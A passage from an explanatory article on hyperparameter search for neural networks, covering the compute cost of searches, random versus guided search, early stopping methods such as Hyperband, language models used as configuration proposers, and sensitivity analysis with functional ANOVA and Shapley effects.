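Final runs also appear to account for a minority of companies' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that they made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. Using documents from stock-market listings, they estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its final-run total comes from one model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

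The rest of the money is an even broader category than Olmo 3's development compute, because it includes experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Olmo 3's 82.2% leaves out the computing used for synthetic data, so its close match with the companies' 77 to 90% is partly a coincidence. Both sources support the claim that most research computing happens outside the final run, but neither gives the share used for tuning.

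### Who can pay, and who can reuse the results

Three of the four searches that covered only part of a grid came from Google, and the fourth came from Facebook. For companies of that size, the cost of these searches is small. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A search costing $1 million would equal about 13 minutes of that spending.

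Even a fraction of such a search can be too much for a university group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their code as a testbed, DomainBed, so that others could put new algorithms through the same search. Each algorithm needs 5,100 runs, which at one hour per run would keep a single GPU busy for seven months. *SWAD* (2021) calls the search too heavy a burden and cuts it to 396 runs per algorithm. It gives the original number as 4,142, probably from a later version of the study. *PGrad* (2023) draws two random configurations for each hidden domain instead of 20. However, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports following the full protocol on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs.

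Reducing the cost of a search can also change how methods are compared. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) introduces a method with three extra hyperparameters and uses a small grid because it finds the DomainBed search too expensive. It chooses the configuration by accuracy on the hidden domain, which a real user would not have. The paper compares its results with DomainBed scores chosen with similar access to that domain, which is fairer than using scores chosen without such access. Still, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard selection on the hidden domain as a valid way to benchmark.

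Sharing the results of a large search lets several studies use the same computation. Each run has a value for every hyperparameter and a score, so researchers can use the same runs to answer many questions. Andrychowicz and colleagues sorted one set of 30,000 runs by loss function, then by learning rate, and so on, without training anything new. Other researchers can use public records to answer new questions, as Schneider and colleagues did with overtuning, or to test new search methods, as Klein and Hutter intended. The records only cover the networks, data and values that someone tried, so researchers can't use them to find the best learning rate for a very different model.

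Reusing published baseline scores saves the most computing for anyone proposing a new method. With the nine DomainBed algorithms already tuned, adding a tenth algorithm takes 5,100 new runs instead of the 51,000 needed to tune all ten. But the comparison is fair only if the new method goes through the same search. When *SWAD* reduced the number of runs, it also redesigned the search space and retuned ordinary training, whose average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.2%. A new method tuned that way and compared with the old published score could have gained 0.9 points from the search alone.

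## Searching without a full grid

A grid with just two values for each of eight hyperparameters takes 256 trials, so a researcher with enough compute for only 60 can't complete it. The simplest way to use the 60 trials is random search, which draws a new value for every hyperparameter in each trial. For settings such as the learning rate, the draws usually follow a logarithmic scale, so in a range from 0.0001 to 0.1, the stretch from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets as many trials on average as the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1.

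### Why random draws usually beat a grid

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) gave the standard argument for random search over grid search. If there are two hyperparameters and only the learning rate matters much, a three-by-three grid tests three learning rates in nine runs, because it repeats each one for every value of the other hyperparameter. Nine random draws test nine learning rates. With eight hyperparameters, a 256-trial grid with two values of each tests two learning rates, while 256 random draws test 256.

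Someone who knew that only the learning rate mattered could try nine learning rates and keep the other setting fixed, but this is hard to know before the search. Bergstra and Bengio studied small networks with seven hyperparameters on eight image datasets, and estimated that between one and four mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other hyperparameters that mattered varied by dataset, so no single small grid would have suited all eight.

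In 2007, a team that included Bergstra and Bengio had tuned such networks on the same datasets with grids averaging 100 trials. Random searches of eight trials did as well or better. Bergstra and Bengio then added options for preprocessing the images, many of which were harmful, and random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 trials, though, it found better networks in this larger space than it had in the smaller one.

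Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 hyperparameters. A grid with two values for each of the 32 would have over four billion configurations, so the 2007 team combined small grids with manual tuning, using 41 trials per dataset on average. Compared with the team's three-layer networks, random search with 128 trials found a better model on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The human tuners could learn from each result before choosing the next trial. They also applied lessons from one dataset to another, so the count of 41 trials understates their effort.

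Random search is easy to run because the trials don't depend on one another. A researcher can start them all at once, add more later, stop early or lose a few to crashed machines, and the completed trials still form a random search, whereas a grid with missing runs no longer covers every combination. To study a single hyperparameter, Bergstra and Bengio recommend drawing one set of random values for all the others and reusing that set for each value of the one under study.

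### What 59 random trials promise

Suppose that a share p of the search space counts as good. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To reach a chance c, the search therefore needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

trials, rounded up. For a 95% chance of landing in the best 5% of the space, n is 58.4, so 59 trials are enough. The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, and 59 trials give the same chance with three hyperparameters as with thirty.

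A configuration in the best 5% of the space ranks in the top twentieth, but its score may not be within 5% of the best score. If only a small region of the space performs well, most of the top twentieth may score well below the best configuration.

The ranges searched also matter. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million weights, and 56% of their random trials ran out of memory. In a space like this, the best 5% of all configurations are the best 11% of those that finish. Adding more useless values to the ranges would not change the chance that a random trial lands in the best 5%, but that 5% would include worse configurations.

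The number of hyperparameters still matters because it can affect p. Suppose there are six, and a good result requires some of them to fall in the right fifth of their range. If all six must, p is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. A grid with one value in every fifth of every range has 15,625 configurations, and one of them is certain to have all six values in the right fifth.

| Hyperparameters that must be in the right fifth | p | Random trials for a 95% chance | Full grid over all six |
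|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/25 | 74 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 1/625 | 1,871 | 15,625 |
| 6 | 1/15,625 | about 46,800 | 15,625 |

When all six hyperparameters matter, random search needs three times as many trials as the grid and still fails one time in twenty. When only two matter, it needs 74 trials. That is far fewer than a grid over all six, but about three times the 25 that a researcher who knew which two mattered would need for a grid over just those.

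Melis and colleagues searched over six hyperparameters and found a good region that covered roughly a fifth of each range. If they had instead drawn about 1,500 settings at random, as many as their tuner tried, they would have had only a 9% chance of landing in that region at least once, although there may have been other good regions.

### Using earlier results to choose the next trial

Random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Feurer and Hutter show how inefficient this can be with a toy example of eight on-off hyperparameters that don't interact, each with one right setting. Drawing configurations at random without repeats takes 128 trials on average to find the best one. Changing one hyperparameter at a time, and keeping the change if the score improves, takes nine.

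Real hyperparameters do interact, so practical methods are more cautious. The best known is Bayesian search (or Bayesian optimization), which works like this:

1. Run a few trials, usually with random configurations.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use the predictions to rate a large number of untried configurations, which takes little time because it involves no training.
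4. Train a network with the highest-rated configuration, add its score to the results and go back to step 2.

The rating in step 3 is often the expected improvement. If f is the lowest loss so far and y is the uncertain loss of a new configuration, the rating is the average of max(f − y, 0). A loss above f counts as zero improvement, since the researcher can ignore that configuration.

Suppose the best loss so far is 3.263. The surrogate predicts a loss of 3.260 for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 3.270 for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.0031 for A and 0.0050 for B, so the search tries B even though A has the lower predicted loss. B's most likely result is slightly worse than the best so far, but B has a fair chance of a much larger gain than A.

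The traditional surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of trials, and its standard form handles conditional hyperparameters poorly. The tool SMAC instead uses a random forest, which needs less computation when there are many trials and handles conditional hyperparameters better.

The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a good group, typically the best 15%, and a bad group, and estimates how common each hyperparameter value is in each group. It then proposes a configuration whose values are common in the good group and rare in the bad one. The basic version models each hyperparameter separately, so it may miss a pair of values that work well only together. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) used a version that models hyperparameters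 jointly.

Bergstra and colleagues introduced TPE in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). They found random search unreliable for deep belief networks and got significantly better results with guided search. In a recent experiment, Ferreira and colleagues also found that guided search did better than random search. They gave each method 24 GPU-hours, in five-minute trials, and repeated each search with three seeds. From a starting loss of about 0.991 bits per byte of text (lower is better), random search reached 0.9873 on average, SMAC 0.9778 and TPE 0.9768. TPE did better partly because it learned to avoid configurations too big for the GPU, and only 11% of its trials ran out of memory.

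Guided search is harder to run in parallel than random search. With 59 machines and one-day runs, a random search of 59 trials takes a day, while a strictly sequential Bayesian search of the same size takes 59 days because each proposal depends on the previous result. The sequential search uses no more GPU-hours, but 59 days is too long for most research projects.

The usual compromise is to run several trials at once, which means choosing some configurations before the surrogate has been updated with the latest scores. Some methods still work well under this constraint. CMA-ES, for example, samples configurations from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution toward those that score best. Feurer and Hutter describe a case in which it tuned 19 hyperparameters on 30 GPUs in parallel and beat leading Bayesian optimization tools.

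A very short search may also barely use its surrogate. In Optuna, a popular tuning library, TPE draws its first ten configurations at random by default, so the surrogate guides only two trials in a search of 12.

### Stopping weak runs early

The other way to save is to make most of the trials shorter. Successive halving starts many configurations on a short run, drops the worst ones, gives the rest a longer run and repeats. Despite the name, a common choice is to keep a third each round. With 81 configurations, and one unit of training (say, one pass over the data) in the first round, the costs are:

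| Round | Configurations | Units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

That makes 405 units in all if every round retrains its networks from scratch. Training all 81 configurations for the full 81 units would take 6,561, about 16 times as much. Continuing from saved networks would lower the 405 to 297, but this is harder when the learning rate is supposed to fall to zero by the end of each run, as it often is.

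Successive halving can try 81 configurations with the 405 units that five full runs would use. The chance of including a configuration from the best 5% of the space is 23% with five random configurations and 98% with 81. Successive halving is therefore a much better use of the same units, provided it doesn't discard the good configuration.

How well successive halving works depends on the length of its first round. If the round is too short, the search may drop good configurations before they outperform the others. If it is too long, the search wastes computing on bad configurations or has to start with fewer. The right length is hard to know in advance, so Hyperband tries several, dividing its budget among versions of successive halving that start with different numbers of configurations.

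With 405 units for each version, one could start 81 configurations at one unit each, while the version at the other extreme would train five configurations for the full 81 units. Five versions would use 2,025 units, still less than a third of 6,561. One version is random search with full-length runs, so Hyperband can't need much more than about five times the compute of random search to do as well, however misleading the short runs are.

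BOHB replaces Hyperband's random draws with proposals from a surrogate model similar to TPE. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used random search and BOHB as baselines for a method that shortens each trial, so that more fit into the same time. In one example, the new method improved on a standard recipe by 3.73%, on random search by 2.07% and on BOHB by 1.52%. BOHB's advantage over random search was therefore only about half a percent, about a third of what random search gained over the standard recipe.

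All these methods rely on early scores predicting final ones, but the ranking of runs can change late in training. Suppose that after b units configuration A has a loss of 3.0 + 0.5/b, and configuration B a loss of 2.8 + 1/√b. A has the lower loss after one unit (3.50 against 3.80) and after nine (3.06 against 3.13). B is ahead by 27 units, and after 81 its loss is 2.91 against A's 3.01. In the search above, B would have to survive three rounds in which every configuration like A scored better.

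This can happen with ordinary settings, such as a learning rate that falls towards the end of a run. Wen and colleagues saw it when they compared optimizers. Hyperband protects against it only through the versions that start with longer runs, which include few configurations.

Lu, Chiang and Sha (2019) point out in *Hyper-parameter Tuning under a Budget Constraint* that the best configuration depends on how much training time is available. Their method forecasts the rest of every loss curve and selects which run to continue after each pass over the data. It can resume a paused run, unlike successive halving, which discards runs permanently.

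Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, also use forecasts, because successive halving uses only the latest score and not the shape of the curve. They assume that the loss after b units follows a power law, α + β·b^(−γ), the same form as the two invented curves above. Small neural networks predict α, β and γ from the configuration, and the search continues the run with the highest expected improvement at full length. With a budget equal to 20 full runs, this method beat seven others, including Hyperband and BOHB, across 59 tasks. However, because the fitted curve is smooth, its forecasts are probably poor for a run whose loss drops suddenly when the learning rate falls.

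### Language models that propose configurations

In the newest searches, a language model chooses the configurations. It receives a description of the task, the allowed values and the scores so far, and returns the next configuration to try. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) re-examines LLAMBO, an early system in which a language model runs the whole Bayesian loop, including predicting scores in place of the surrogate.

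The evidence on whether language models choose hyperparameters better than older methods is mixed. Ferreira and colleagues had Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, choose values for the same 14 hyperparameters. The search ended between 0.9862 and 0.9904 bits per byte (lower is better), depending on the system around the model, while random search reached 0.9873 and TPE 0.9768. One system stayed so close to its starting configuration that it hardly improved. A version of LLAMBO strayed too far from it, and 48% of its trials ran out of memory even though its prompts listed the earlier failures.

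Letting the model rewrite the training code worked better. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, reached 0.9770 this way, matching TPE.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more favorable result. The team built LLMTuna to tune each training recipe in a study of whether language models benefit from training on synthetic data before ordinary text. For one recipe, they compared LLMTuna with TPE on the same eight hyperparameters, from the same starting configuration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposing configurations, LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial. TPE's best score in 30 trials was 0.9808, on trial 22.

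This comparison uses only one search with each tool, and the best score from a search tends to overstate how well the winning configuration performs. For what seems to be the same recipe and amount of computing, Stern and colleagues report an average of 0.9803 over three seeds in their main results, which is much closer to TPE's best score than to LLMTuna's. TPE's winner might also do worse on retraining, so it's unclear how much of the 0.0028 gap would remain. LLMTuna's speed is more impressive than its margin, since it had already beaten TPE's eventual best score by the tenth trial.

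*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) reports the broadest win for a language model. They fine-tuned a neural network that predicts the solutions of physics equations, and gave each search method 20 trials. The hyperparameters the language model chose gave a lower test error than random search's in all 36 matched searches, and a lower error than TPE's in 35. In an extra check on two of the 12 tasks, TPE still did worse than the language model when given 25 trials.

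The number of trials may explain much of the disagreement. With five-minute trials, Ferreira and colleagues' TPE searches ran for about 317 trials each, which gave the surrogate plenty of data. Twenty or thirty trials give it little, and Chan and Mora Jimenez note that TPE was still improving at trial 20 in several searches. They also used a different proposer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting, whereas Ferreira and colleagues used Qwen with reasoning switched off. No experiment here separates the effect of the number of trials from that of the proposer, but a language model looks most promising when each run takes a lot of compute and a search is limited to a few dozen runs.

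The two approaches also combine well. In Ferreira and colleagues' best system, Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials a language model receives CMA-ES's internal state and can change the proposal. With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739, the lowest average in the study. Involving the language model more often didn't help. When the 27-billion-weight Qwen model handled 80% of the trials, the result was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) likewise found that a combination beat LLAMBO at tuning LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

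### What the proposer costs and what it already knows

Most of these comparisons leave out the language model's computation. Ferreira and colleagues excluded its running time from the 24-hour budget. Stern and colleagues compared LLMTuna with TPE by number of trials, as did Chan and Mora Jimenez, who acknowledge that their methods use different amounts of computation. Their language model produced three candidate configurations for every one it tested. Counting trials gives the same weight to a proposal that takes minutes of reasoning and one that TPE computes almost instantly.

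Using a language model to propose settings can add very little to the cost of a search. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZero*, used one to tune the reinforcement learning of other language models. It proposed new settings during training and stopped 62% of the runs early, which they estimate saved 40 to 60% of the GPU time. Using the language model cost $48 across four tasks, each of which took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, that $48 would be about 0.2% of the total cost.

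A careless design can be much more expensive. Fang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose coding agent that kept its whole conversation in memory, and it cost $3,545. LLMZero matched or beat it on all four tasks with eight trials each.

The proposer's share also rises when trials are short. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) tuned software settings rather than neural networks, measuring at most 24 configurations per search. The language model added about half a cent and 3.5 minutes to each search, while a simple method with no language model finished in 0.04 seconds. The search with the language model was among the statistically best methods on 39 of 49 datasets, compared with 32 for the simple method. An extra 3.5 minutes hardly matters when training runs last hours, but with five-minute trials like Ferreira and colleagues', even one minute per proposal would make the search 20% longer.

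Prior knowledge is harder to quantify. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's search with random search on small tables of data, using older methods such as random forests rather than deep learning. After one trial, the language model's search scored 88.7% accuracy and random search scored 83.7%. But that first trial was a default configuration that the program ran before it consulted the language model, so the early lead did not come from the language model's knowledge.

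When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default, the language model led by 0.20 percentage points after two trials. The lead was gone after five, and after 12 the model was 0.37 points behind. On new data, its proposals did not improve on the default.

Chan and Mora Jimenez's search had no default configuration to start from, so its head start came from the model. The model's median first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, beat 91.7% of random configurations. By the formula for random search, eight random trials have an even chance of doing that well. Describing the equation as a different type doubled the median learning rate the model proposed. When the researchers shuffled the earlier scores among the configurations, its next proposal changed, so it was using the feedback, though not necessarily well. But the best of 20 random draws usually beats a proposal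 as good as the median first one, so the first proposal alone can't explain the wins over random search.

LLMTuna's prompt also named the three hyperparameters that account for most of the result (the network's depth and two learning rates) and summarized the training code. TPE had the same ranges and starting configuration but none of this advice. The comparison therefore shows that a language model with expert advice can beat TPE without it. That result is useful to someone who has such advice and wants one good model, but it is weaker evidence that the language model is the better search method. A fairer test would turn the same advice into narrower ranges for TPE, or remove it from the prompt.

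A language model's prior knowledge is a bigger problem when the search is part of a comparison between training methods. The model was probably trained on far more text about AdamW than about an optimizer published last month, so it might tune AdamW better in the same number of trials. The same could apply to Stern and colleagues' main experiments, where recipes that began with synthetic data never beat ordinary training on text for the same total computing. Ordinary training is more familiar, and it had four hyperparameters to tune within the limit of 30 trials, while most of the synthetic recipes had eight to tune within the same limit. Nothing in their results shows that this changed the outcome, and repeating a few of the searches with random search or TPE would be a way to check that takes fairly little computing.

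## Sensitivity analysis: deciding which hyperparameters to leave alone

Sensitivity analysis measures how much performance changes when each hyperparameter changes, which helps a researcher choose which ones to fix. With eight hyperparameters and four values of each, a full grid has 65,536 configurations. If the researcher fixes five of the eight, the grid shrinks to 4³ = 64. The researcher could then try ten values for each of the remaining three in only 1,000 trials.

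Random search gains less from fixing hyperparameters, because varying one that has no effect doesn't make a good draw any less likely. Fixing one helps mainly when some of its values are harmful, since a safe value avoids wasting trials on them. In Bayesian search, fixing hyperparameters also reduces the number of dimensions the surrogate has to model.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

The simplest analysis is a one-at-a-time sweep around a starting configuration, like Wen and colleagues' 20 runs for AdamW. For d hyperparameters with k values each, it takes 1 + d(k − 1) trials, so eight hyperparameters with four values each need 25 trials.

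Coordinate descent uses the same kind of sweep to search for good settings. The researcher tries every value of the first hyperparameter, keeps the best one and moves on to the next. After the last hyperparameter, the researcher starts another pass, and stops when a whole pass brings no improvement. With k values for each of d hyperparameters, each pass takes about k × d trials. Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers this way.

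In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) used one-at-a-time sweeps to compare five optimizers, including Adam, Lion and SGD. They first tried nine learning rates for each optimizer, each about three times the previous one. They then fixed the learning rate at its best value and varied the momentum. Finally, they fixed both and varied weight decay, warmup, batch size, β₂ and ε, one at a time, on a model with 150 million weights. A full grid with four values for each of these seven hyperparameters would have taken 16,384 runs per optimizer.

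The learning rate and momentum mattered most. Changing any other single setting lowered the validation loss by at most 0.02, although large batches hurt every optimizer and extreme values of β₂ hurt Lion. A difference of 0.02 is negligible for most engineers, but it could decide a close comparison of optimizers.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their sweeps may miss interactions, probably including one between batch size and learning rate, and say that checking was beyond their budget. Because they chose each learning rate at a batch size of 256, their results can't show how much retuning it would have reduced the harm from larger batches.

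A small example shows how badly an interaction can mislead this kind of search. Suppose two hyperparameters, x and y, each take the values 0 to 4, and the loss is

10(x − y)² + (x + y − 6)²

The first term is a heavy penalty for any mismatch between x and y. The second is a lighter penalty for a total other than 6. The losses are:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
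| **x = 0** | 36 | 35 | 56 | 99 | 164 |
| **x = 1** | 35 | 16 | 19 | 44 | 91 |
| **x = 2** | 56 | 19 | 4 | 11 | 40 |
| **x = 3** | 99 | 44 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| **x = 4** | 164 | 91 | 40 | 11 | 4 |

The loss is 16 at (1, 1). Moving both x and y to 2 lowers it to 4, and moving both to 3 lowers it to 0, the best on the grid. But changing only x or only y from (1, 1) raises the loss to at least 19, so both hyperparameters look well tuned when varied one at a time. If coordinate descent tunes x first, it reaches (3, 3) from only five of the 25 starting points. From ten others it stops at (1, 1), and more passes don't help.

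Choosing different variables would solve this particular problem. In terms of the difference u = x − y and the sum v = x + y, the loss is 10u² + (v − 6)², which has no interaction, so tuning u and v separately works. A similar change helps with AdamW, which shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, so raising the learning rate η also strengthens the shrinkage unless the researcher lowers the weight decay λ to match. Searching over η and the product ηλ removes that link, though the two may still interact in other ways.

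In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) tested five learning rates with five weight decays on language models of several sizes. At 1.43 billion weights, they found that tuning the learning rate first and the weight decay second could miss the best pair by several percent.

### Splitting the variance

One-at-a-time results also depend on where the analysis starts. Here is an invented example in which a high learning rate works only with a long warmup, and higher scores are better:

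| | Short warmup | Long warmup |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | 0 | 0 |
| **High learning rate** | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who starts with the low learning rate and short warmup sees no change from altering either one, and might hold both fixed. If the same researcher starts with the high learning rate and long warmup, changing either one loses all four points, so the researcher would call both essential.

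Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, deal with this by averaging over all the settings of the other hyperparameters. Their method, functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), splits the variance of the scores into a part for each hyperparameter and a part for each interaction. In the table, the mean score is 1 and the variance is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3. The calculation then goes as follows:

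1. The low learning rate averages 0 and the high one averages 2. These are 1 below and 1 above the mean, so the learning rate's own contribution, its main effect, has a variance of 1.
2. The same sum for warmup also gives 1.
3. If the two main effects simply added up, the four scores would be −1, 1, 1 and 3. The real scores differ from these by 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is a variance of 1 for the interaction.

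Each main effect and the interaction therefore explain a third of the variance. In general, if V_U is the variance that belongs to a set U of hyperparameters, then

V = sum of V_U over all sets U, and importance of U = V_U / V

Eight hyperparameters form 255 such sets. The method lets a researcher stop at pairs, which leaves eight main effects and 28 pairwise interactions.

An exact calculation would need the score of every configuration, so Hutter and colleagues instead fit a random forest to trials that a search has already run, and analyze its predictions. Each tree divides the search space into boxes and predicts one score per box. The program can then compute the averages from the sizes of the boxes, without listing the configurations or training another network. In their experiments, a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation, even in very large search spaces. This is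 consistent with Bergstra and Bengio's estimate that one to four of seven hyperparameters mattered on any one dataset.

Functional ANOVA's results depend on how well the forest predicts scores. The method gives every part of the search space equal weight, but a Bayesian search runs most of its trials in the parts that look promising, so a forest fitted to those trials may predict poorly elsewhere. Fitting it to random trials is safer. A hyperparameter's share of the variance also doesn't show whether to raise or lower it, as *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out. The average score for each value, which the method already computes, is more useful for that.

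*Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) measured hyperparameter importance in two ways. Functional ANOVA, which averages over the whole search space, ranked the number of layers first, ahead of the learning rate. A local measure, which changes one hyperparameter of the best configuration at a time, ranked the learning rate first. The number of layers therefore matters most when choosing a configuration at random, but changing the learning rate can do more harm to a network that is already good. The local measure is closer to what someone tuning such a network needs, although it misses interactions between hyperparameters.

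### Shapley effects and rankings

Functional ANOVA attributes a third of the variance in the two-by-two table to the interaction between learning rate and warmup, and assigns it to neither hyperparameter alone. Shapley effects, which come from a method for dividing a game's winnings among its players, divide that third between them. If we learn the hyperparameters' values one at a time, we can credit each with the extra variance it explains. A hyperparameter's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. The learning rate explains a third of the variance if it comes first and adds two thirds if it comes second, because the interaction then counts too, so its Shapley effect is a half. Warmup also gets a half, and the effects always sum to one.

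Shapley effects are a safer basis than main effects alone for deciding which hyperparameters to fix. If the scores in the table were 4, 0, 0 and 4, each hyperparameter would have a main effect of zero, and a researcher who looked only at main effects would fix both. Each would still have a Shapley effect of a half.

In *Which Hyperparameters Matter?*, Aung, Shin and colleagues (2026) used Shapley effects to measure how much each hyperparameter influenced accuracy and training time in three small networks with seven or eight hyperparameters. They ran coarse grids of 288 to 384 configurations, with two or three values per hyperparameter. They classed a hyperparameter as non-influential if its share of the variance fell below a threshold for both accuracy and training time. They suggest fixing such hyperparameters, or giving them fewer values, in a later and finer search.

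Because the effects always sum to one, they can't be used to tell whether there was much variation to explain. In a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the hyperparameters had fairly similar effects, and Aung and colleagues conclude that the task is not very sensitive to them. Similar effects could just as well come from a task on which every hyperparameter matters a great deal. The narrow range of accuracy, from about 83% to 86%, is better evidence for their conclusion. Each configuration was run only once, so some of that three-point range is luck. Random differences between runs look like complicated interactions, which the Shapley calculation spreads almost evenly among the hyperparameters.

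Estimating variance shares can take many trainings. In *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022) report that the usual sampling method needs (d + 2) × n trainings, where d is the number of hyperparameters and n sets the precision. With eight hyperparameters and n = 100, that is 1,000 trainings. Their alternative needs only n. It measures how strongly a hyperparameter's value is related to whether a configuration is among the best. For example, if each activation function is as common among the best networks as among all networks, the choice seems to have little effect on reaching the top group. Testing hyperparameters one at a time would miss a pair that matters only in combination, like the one that scores 4, 0, 0 and 4, so Novello and colleagues adapt the measure to handle interactions. They tune the important hyperparameters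 first and the rest afterwards. They also look for hyperparameters that affect a network's speed but not its error, which a researcher can set to the fastest value.

A researcher with a tuned configuration from an earlier project may only want to know which settings to tune again. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, designed a score for this that uses rankings instead of variance. For one hyperparameter with m values, it works like this:

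1. Rank the m values by performance in each situation, giving values with overlapping results the same average rank.
2. For each value, take its highest rank minus its lowest across the situations, and divide by m − 1.
3. Average the results over the m values.

If three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the second step gives 1, 0 and 1, and the score is 2/3. A score of zero means the ranking never changes. A hyperparameter can greatly affect performance and still score zero, in which case the researcher has to tune it once but can then leave it alone.

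Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyperparameters of two game-playing agents on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 runs. The ranking of each hyperparameter's values was mostly similar for the two agents, but it mostly changed when the agents trained on a hundred times as much play. Rankings differed most between games, and the best batch size in one game could be the worst in another.

The tiny constant in the update step, ε, was one of the two hyperparameters that most needed retuning for longer training, even though it looks like the safest one to fix. For one agent, the ranking of the best ε values changed between short and long training. Reinforcement learning may be unusually prone to this, since the agent's own behavior changes the data it learns from. Still, a hyperparameter's name and purpose are weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

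### How the range changes the answer

A hyperparameter's share of the variance depends on the values that the researcher chose to include. Suppose the loss is x² + y², with both hyperparameters spread evenly from −1 to 1. Each explains half of the variance. If x instead runs from −2 to 2, the variance of x² rises by a factor of 16, because it grows with the fourth power of the range. x then explains 16/17 of the total, or 94%, and y's share falls to 6%, although y affects the loss as much as before.

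*Mix, Don't Tune* shows how large this effect can be. Jeha and colleagues had only 200 million tokens of Arabic text, so they had to repeat it many times during training. They tested whether mixing in English text helped more than tuning the learning rate and weight decay. For each model size, they set up a grid of seven mixtures, five learning rates and five weight decays.

On the full grid for the 1.43-billion-weight model, learning rate and weight decay explained more of the variance in the loss on Arabic text than the mixture did. When the researchers kept only the 13 pairs of learning rate and weight decay (of 25) whose average loss was within 12% of the best, the mixture explained 87% of the variance. Loosening the limit to 14% added two more pairs and reduced the mixture's share to 52%.

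The results also depend on where the search region is centered. In a small region around the best pair, the mixture explained about 89% of the variance. In a region around the pair carried over from a 150-million-weight model, it explained 24%, and about half of the variance lay in interactions. The second figure is more relevant to a researcher who hasn't yet searched the large model, because they don't know where its best pair is.

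The full grid helps identify settings that can ruin a run, and the narrower grid helps identify what is worth tuning once the researcher has avoided those settings. For the 1.43-billion-weight model, mixing in English lowered the Arabic loss by 12.9%, while also tuning the learning rate and weight decay gained less than a further 1%. This supports the advice in the title, at least for this pair of languages. Each configuration had only one run, but a 12.9% reduction is far too large to attribute to seed variation.

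Bad configurations can also make hyperparameters look less important than they are. In the grid of 62,208 small networks, Klein and Hutter found that the learning rate had the largest main effect, but that all the main effects were very small. A few combinations of settings produced huge errors, so interactions accounted for most of the variance. They recommend analyzing only the best configurations to learn which hyperparameters matter among reasonable networks.

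### Adkins, Bowling and White's two measures

A method that performs well only after careful tuning for each task is less useful than its best scores suggest. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) set out to measure this dependence in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They were concerned that new algorithms keep adding hyperparameters. By their count, the game-playing algorithm DQN had 16 in 2013, and DreamerV3 had 41 ten years later.

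They studied PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains two networks at once. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Adkins and colleagues tuned four hyperparameters: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, a bonus for trying varied actions, and a mixing parameter that sets how far the training targets rely on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions. Five values each make 5⁴ = 625 settings. (The paper's list for the actor's learning rate has only four values, but the total of 625 needs five.)

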